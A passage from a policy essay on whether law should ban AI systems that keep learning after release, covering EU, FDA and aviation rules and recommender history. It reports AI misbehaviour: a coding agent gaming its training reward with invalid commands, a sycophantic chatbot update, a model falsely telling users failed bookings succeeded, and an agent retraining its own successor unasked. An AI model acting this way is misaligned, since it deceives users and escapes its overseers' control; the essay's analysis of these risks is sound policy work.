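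The literal ban would also forbid some repairs, a flaw the table does not show. When live data shows that an update has damaged a model, operators normally restore an earlier version, which changes a deployed system's weights in response to data from its use. Subtracting a poisoned message from a spam filter's word counts is also such a change. A workable rule would have to exempt both and define how much retraining counts as repair.

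### Rules that already allow learning after release

The European Union's AI Act treats learning after release as a normal property of some AI systems. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that a frozen model is still an AI system under the Act. The Act's main duties depend on what a system is for, and an online learner does not face extra duties merely for learning.

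Providers of "high-risk" systems, in areas such as hiring, credit and education, have to meet specific conditions if the system continues to learn:

- Article 15 requires them to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops.
- The same article requires measures against attempts to manipulate the training data, where appropriate.
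- Under Article 43, a change does not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new conformity assessment, if the provider fixed it in advance and documented it at the first assessment.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and retrains it every month on employers' decisions. If the original assessment described the retraining and its limits, the company can release each version without repeating the assessment. Using the software to rank applicants for promotion as well would fall outside the plan. The feedback rule also matters, because applicants the software ranks low seldom get interviews, so the company seldom gets evidence that a low ranking was wrong.

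Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Advertising, spam filtering and entertainment recommendations are not on the high-risk list, so the six systems in the table could keep learning. The list does include AI that places targeted job advertisements, so the same ad model could be subject to these conditions on learning when it places job ads but not when it places shoe ads.

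A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, deals with recommenders more directly. It requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling users. This limits the data that version can use, but not how often its model is updated. Limiting the data is the better way to address recommendations that narrow around a person's recent behaviour, because this narrowing can happen even when the model's weights are fixed.

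In 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance covers changes that software installs automatically as well as those that people install.

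Suppose a company makes software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows retraining every three months on new scans. Each new version must flag at least 90% of the 200 stroke scans in a fixed test set, and no more than 5% of the 800 scans without strokes. One version flags 184 of the stroke scans (92%) and 36 of the others (4.5%), so the company can release it without a new application. The next flags only 178 of the stroke scans (89%), so the company keeps using the previous version. To make the software detect tumours too, the company would generally need to apply again.

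This resembles the automatic tests that recommender companies run before sending out new weights, but the FDA sees the tests and thresholds beforehand, and the company cannot quietly relax them. The method doesn't require a three-month interval, but it does require a reliable way to know the right answer. Doctors can confirm a stroke, whereas a click is weak evidence that a recommendation was good for the person who clicked.

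The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that learn before approval and are frozen when the agency approves them. A manufacturer can improve a model and have the new version approved, but the guidance offers no way to certify a model that keeps learning in service.

That is close to a literal ban on online learning within one industry, though it leaves such systems out of the approval route rather than making them a crime. It suits aviation because regulators approve a specific configuration, and crews and engineers need to know that each aircraft behaves like the one that passed the tests. An error could kill hundreds of people, and the physics of flight, unlike advertisements, does not change from week to week.

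### Ways to narrow a ban

Drafters who want to exempt ordinary recommenders could limit a ban by purpose, capability, computing power, developer or size of change. Each limit would exempt some systems they meant to ban or ban some they meant to exempt.

A ban limited by purpose might exempt advertising, spam filtering and recommendation. It would still cover anything not on that list, such as a bank's fraud detector, which also has to keep up with people trying to beat it. The exemption could also allow what the drafters were worried about. Meta has used AI agents to explore changes to its ad-ranking models. The agents' purpose is advertising, but they automate part of AI research, the first precursor trait on the Sanders and Casar list.

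A limit based on capability would apply only to systems that can do something dangerous, such as help to build weapons or automate research. It fits the worry behind the bills best, because a model that predicts ad clicks has no such ability however often it is updated. But a capability test covers only the weights on the day of the test, and a model that passes could acquire the ability through later updates. A rule would need to require tests often enough to catch the change. A strict ban on updating dangerous models would also block useful corrections, such as teaching a chatbot to refuse a newly discovered kind of harmful request.

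Computing power is easier to measure. The Sanders and Casar bill sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, far more than most click models use. Suppose a system like Tencent's learns from 30 billion examples a day and each takes a billion operations, a figure invented for illustration. It would use 3 × 10^19 operations a day and need about 900 years to reach the threshold. If each example took a hundred times as many operations, it would need about nine years. A recommender that never stops training could therefore become "advanced AI" just because its operations add up over the years, unless the law counts them over a fixed period or per training run. The threshold would also miss an agent that can rewrite its own training code if developers built it with 10^24 operations.

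Only a few companies build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, so a ban could simply name them. But two of those companies, Google and Meta, also run advertising models. If the ban covered everything the named companies deploy, Google could not update its click model or Gmail's spam filter, while Pinterest and Yandex could keep updating similar systems. The ban would also not apply to a new company until it was added to the list.

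Becker's bill avoids part of this problem by concentrating on developers' most advanced models. But its cap on the share of computing power could allow one company and forbid another to do the same amount of the work that the bill is meant to slow. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the cap is 10% and that two companies each spend 10 units of computing power on recursive self-improvement. One builds only frontier models and uses 50 units in total, so its share is 20% and it breaks the rule. The other also trains advertising models and recommenders and uses 200 units in total, so its share is 5% and it complies. The law could prevent this by counting only the computing power that goes into frontier models when calculating the share.

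Limiting the size of each change seems to separate small corrections from transformations, but the limit would not work well if it applied to the weights themselves. In a neural network, swapping two units in a layer along with their connections changes many weights but no predictions. Retraining from scratch can give every weight a new value while leaving the model's behaviour much the same, so the rule would wrongly cover a routine daily retrain.

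Measuring changes in behaviour is better, but a limit on each step, like a test that compares each version only with the one before, lets small changes add up. If a rule let each update raise a model's average prediction by 0.1%, a recommender with 144 updates a day could raise it by 15.5% in a day. The limit would have to apply to the total change since a person last approved a version. Even then, a model can get much worse for one group of users while its average prediction stays the same.

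Combining limits would work better than relying on any one. A ban could cover general-purpose models above a computing threshold or with a dangerous capability, and forbid them to choose or write changes to their own weights, training code or objectives without a person's approval. It would exempt all six systems in the table but cover an agent that redesigns its successor, even if the agent's own weights stayed frozen. It would not cover a general-purpose chatbot whose engineers set up a fixed program to update it hourly from users' conversations. Whether such a chatbot should be treated like the recommenders or needs its own rule depends on how far the experience with narrow models applies to general ones.

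## Whether the record applies to general-purpose AI

A program that updated a chatbot every hour from its users' conversations would work much like the trainer behind a streaming recommender. Anyone who wants the law to treat the two alike can argue from precedent:

1. Companies have let models learn from live data for about two decades, on some of the world's busiest services.
2. That learning has never led to a loss of control, meaning that operators could no longer stop or correct a model.
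3. A general-purpose model that learns from its users is doing the same kind of thing.
4. A ban on learning after release is therefore needless.

The claim about scale is sound, but the precedent is narrower than it seems. In nearly all of these systems a separate trainer produces the new weights, and many operators test them before deploying them. The two decades of use are a precedent for frequent updates with automatic checks and a saved version to restore. They provide little evidence about a model that changes while serving people, because companies have rarely built one.

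### What a clean record can show

No operator lost the ability to stop the model or restore an older version in any of the failures described earlier. Medical researchers also have to judge how much an absence of cases proves when a trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise such trials, gives a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If none of n patients had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, provided n is above about 30. This is because if each patient has a probability p of the side effect, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

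Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 companies have each run an online learner for 20 years without a loss of control. That is 2,000 system-years, so the yearly rate is probably below 3/2,000, or 0.15% per system. At that limit, the 100 systems together would have one such event about every seven years. A record like this rules out a common hazard but not a rare one, and even a rare hazard matters if it could cause a catastrophe.

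The calculation also assumes that people would have noticed and reported any event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial looked for harms, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point with burglaries, where a lack of reports from a city is good evidence only if residents report truthfully. If people would recognise and publish only one event in ten, the limit in the example rises from 0.15% to 1.5%.

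The problem is worse for slow social harm, because there may be no event to report. Gauthier and colleagues needed a large experiment to detect the effect of X's feed on political opinions, and no engineer would have filed an incident report about it. A recommender could change its users' opinions a little for years without any incident appearing in the record.

Another assumption is that the system-years are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) examined this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, for software such as the safety system of a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming independent, identical trials can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software can be very likely to run for a long time without failing and still have an undesirably high probability of failure. Online learners have similar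 designs, so they may all share the same weakness. In the extreme case, where all 100 systems would fail in the same year or not at all, the record contains only 20 trials and the upper limit is 14% a year.

Most importantly, the bound holds only for similar systems. No click model has ever resisted being switched off, but a click model is a formula that returns one number, so it has no means of resisting whether it is frozen or updated. For language models, there are very few system-years. Cursor, the coding company, described frequent updates to one model in September 2025 and to another in March 2026. If both have run without a loss of control until December 2026, that makes about two system-years, and the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate of loss of control is 78%.

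### The same step with a wider reach

There are good reasons to treat the two kinds of learning as one. A language model's weights are numbers, like a click model's, and developers usually update them with the same gradient step. If the step itself were dangerous, two decades of use should have produced some sign of it.

The weights in the two kinds of system control very different things, however. A ranker orders a list that other software has drawn up, so its worst possible choice is the worst item on the list. A language model can write any text, and a language-model agent can also run programs, send messages and edit files. Google checked its video frames in advance and MSN's editors chose their articles, but no one can do the same for all of a language model's possible outputs.

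Another difference is that a ranker's updates mostly keep it current without changing its job. Wilf-Townsend points out that learning in use could give a general-purpose model a new capacity, such as the ability to conduct a cyberattack, or bring back biases or behaviours that the developer had trained out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that talks to security researchers all day and gradually gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities, though nobody intended it to.

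A language model's refusals are stored in the same weights as its skills, so training one can damage the other. Click models have no comparable safety training that could be damaged. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which further training on as few as ten adversarial examples compromised a model's safety training. Further training on harmless general-purpose instructions also weakened it.

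Ordinary user feedback could have the same effect without any attack. Suppose 1,000 people object to a refusal and say they need the information for legitimate work. Of these, 950 are telling the truth and 50 are lying. If the model gives way, all 1,000 are pleased and give feedback that favours giving way next time. The people whom the 50 go on to harm are not in the conversation, so they give no feedback.

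This also makes the automatic checks that recommender companies rely on less useful for chatbots. ByteDance can test new weights against the next few minutes of clicks, because the model is supposed to predict clicks. A chatbot's operator can't tell from its traffic whether the latest version would help someone build a weapon, and so has to test for that separately after each update.

### Coding assistants that learn from their users

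Some language models are already updated as often as recommender systems. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next change as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts it by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and that they train it on which suggestions people accept.

Their simplified example gives the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Training therefore pushes the model to show nothing when the chance is below 25%. The real reward is more complicated and depends on the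 length of the suggestion, among other things.

The training method works only on suggestions that came from the version being trained. YouTube's engineers corrected for data from older versions with a ratio of probabilities, while Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their reactions. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which roughly 25 to 33 million requests arrive.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. People therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the gain was almost entirely in fewer interruptions. Tab is close to a recommender in its risks as well as its update schedule, because it proposes a small edit and a person decides whether to use it.

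Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has more freedom, since it reads files, runs commands and makes its own edits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can produce a new version about every five hours. Cursor turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions into rewards, updates all the weights, then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. In a live comparison, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

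The training rewarded unintended behavior in two cases. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. If a success scores 1 and a failure −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success scores −0.6 on average, while issuing an invalid command effectively scores 0 because the example is discarded. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and the engineers stopped this by counting such commands as failures. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers noticed that the edit rate was falling and changed the reward.

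Both faults were harmless and short-lived, but the broken commands are a real departure from the older systems, because a click model cannot keep an example out of its own training data. Composer learned to do so because of a badly designed reward, and it did not need any plan to influence its own training.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because people who want working code complain when they don't get it. They say each attempt amounts to a bug report. This is a fair argument for code, though it depends on users being able to see the failure and disliking it.

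### When users like the fault

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

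An invented example shows how that can happen without anyone meaning to reward flattery. The main reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for a fifth as much as the main reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.90 to 0.78. If they count for three-fifths as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10.

Offline evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

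Both sides can use this case. It was a batch update, released after human review, and the weights did not change from one conversation to the next. The update would have passed a rule requiring a person to approve each version, so the failure is not specific to online learning. But OpenAI took three days of watching real use to recognise the problem. At Composer's pace, a developer would have released about 14 more versions in that time, each trained partly on people's reactions to a flattering model.

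*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training a language model on user feedback can lead to. The researchers started with an open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which already had safety training. Simulated users chatted with the model and rated the conversations. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones, then repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, when a travel-booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and rated the good news highly.

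In another experiment, only 2% of simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. A reviewer who read 30 randomly chosen conversations would have a 55% chance of missing those users entirely. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores more than the behaviour, and filtering out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

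The users in these experiments were language models, and Williams and colleagues do not claim that they represent real users in every setting. The result is evidence of what this kind of training can teach a model to do if a few people reward bad behaviour, which seems a modest assumption. As in the recommender simulations of Russell's argument, the problem comes from what the training rewards. The model's weights stayed fixed during each round of conversations.

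Companies train chatbots on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers trained small models to predict how users would react to a reply. They tried many signals and kept two for choosing training examples: the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user would keep chatting.

### What 2026 added

In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. In November 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) still described a language model as something that developers train once and freeze. Among systems with a detailed public account, Composer is probably the closest to an exception. But research on learning after release has moved quickly.

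*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to learn from raw conversations without ratings. The method treats the user's next message as hindsight about the previous answer and uses it to derive a training signal for each token of that answer. It handles irrelevant replies well but, according to the paper, cannot by itself tell a well-meant signal from a hostile one. Users could reward evasive or rule-breaking answers by responding well to them. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar cycle in which a deployed model gathers experience, and developers consolidate it into the weights and redeploy the improved model to gather more.

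The results of the longest test so far are less encouraging. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulated lives of small language models, some lasting a year. Each day a model got 30 tasks, such as finding a product in a simulated shop. Each night the trainer updated a small add-on set of weights, using the day's attempts that a judge had accepted as successes.

When the model judged its own work, it improved and then declined. Kongsilp also built a separate, frozen model to read users' reactions. One version misclassified polite thanks as approval, and three of the five models trained on its judgments collapsed after the first night. A more careful version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with it performed nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes. By day 60 they had declined to the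 level of the models that judged themselves, because clear verdicts were scarce.

In a customer-service test, the customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. A judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Ad companies learn from clicks, which directly record what they want to predict, but a customer's thanks are a poor record of whether a job was done. Two decades of learning from clicks therefore provide little evidence about learning from conversation.

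Fan and colleagues removed the trainer. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights its marked answers to practice maths problems, a limited number of trial runs and access to its own weights. They blocked gradient training, so the model had to work out what was wrong and write the new values itself. It withdrew its edit in five of its first eight sessions. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. A 9-billion-weight model from the same family submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Each session began from the original weights, so no edit has yet built on an earlier one.

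By the test proposed earlier, this is self-modification, because the model's own output determined the change. Yet a literal ban might miss it, because the model learned from practice problems and not from data about its use. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reports a less deliberate case. In its controlled experiments, a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that future copies of itself would run on, though nobody had asked it to.

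### Bounded adaptation and frozen evaluations

Industrial control is an older precedent than advertising. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, the essay that proposes the closed-loop restriction described earlier, guesses that such a moratorium would make the world perhaps 20% safer. Jordan Reynolds replied that factories have long run neural networks in closed loops, within limits engineers set on how fast, how far and in which direction the system may change a setting. Reynolds thinks any rule about humans in the loop should start from how engineers have already solved such problems.

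Suppose a neural network controls a furnace's gas valve, which is half open. The engineers allow it to move the valve by at most two percentage points a minute and never beyond 70%. If the network learns something absurd and signals for the valve to open fully, the valve stops at 70% after ten minutes. The limits work whatever the network has learned, because they are outside the network and apply to a quantity whose safe range the engineers know.

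This is a strong argument against banning feedback as such, and part of it carries over to language models. An operator can cap an agent's spending, or deny it access to its own weights and to training tools. But the limits Reynolds describes apply to valves and similar settings, so they are evidence that operators can contain a faulty controller. They do not show how to keep a model's knowledge or judgement within bounds while its weights change, and nobody knows how to define a safe range for advice.

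The Oxford piece suggests the closest equivalent, a "drift bound" that would trigger a new evaluation once a model had moved a set distance from the version evaluators tested. This would require a measure of distance that tracks safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* cites work in which safety held steady as the weights moved, then collapsed at a boundary. If that is typical, a model could be well inside its bound after one update and unsafe after the next. The Oxford piece also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but says researchers do not yet have the tools to do this.

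The opposing case is that nearly all present safety work assumes a fixed model. Once the weights change, an evaluator's report describes a model no longer in use. Frequent retesting creates another problem, because test sessions may enter the training data and teach the model to pass tests. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says freezing a model's weights is good for now, because a model that learned from every user's feedback would be easy for bad actors to corrupt, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training.

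This case is also stronger than the one against streaming recommenders, because the operators' interests differ. A bad update to a click model costs the company money within hours, so the company has good reason to test updates and roll back bad ones even without a law. An update that makes a chatbot more flattering, or quicker to give in, may improve the metrics the company watches. Commercial pressure partly explains the clean record, and the operator of a general-purpose model that learns from approval may not face the same pressure.

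None of this establishes that a ban is the right response. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts that daily updates would undermine checks made before release, and concludes that governments should not commit to fixed rules yet. He would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections to a single test at launch. He also expects companies to release their strongest models sooner, because models kept for internal use would have no outside users to learn from. An inspector who checked a model like Composer once a quarter could examine one of more than 400 versions.
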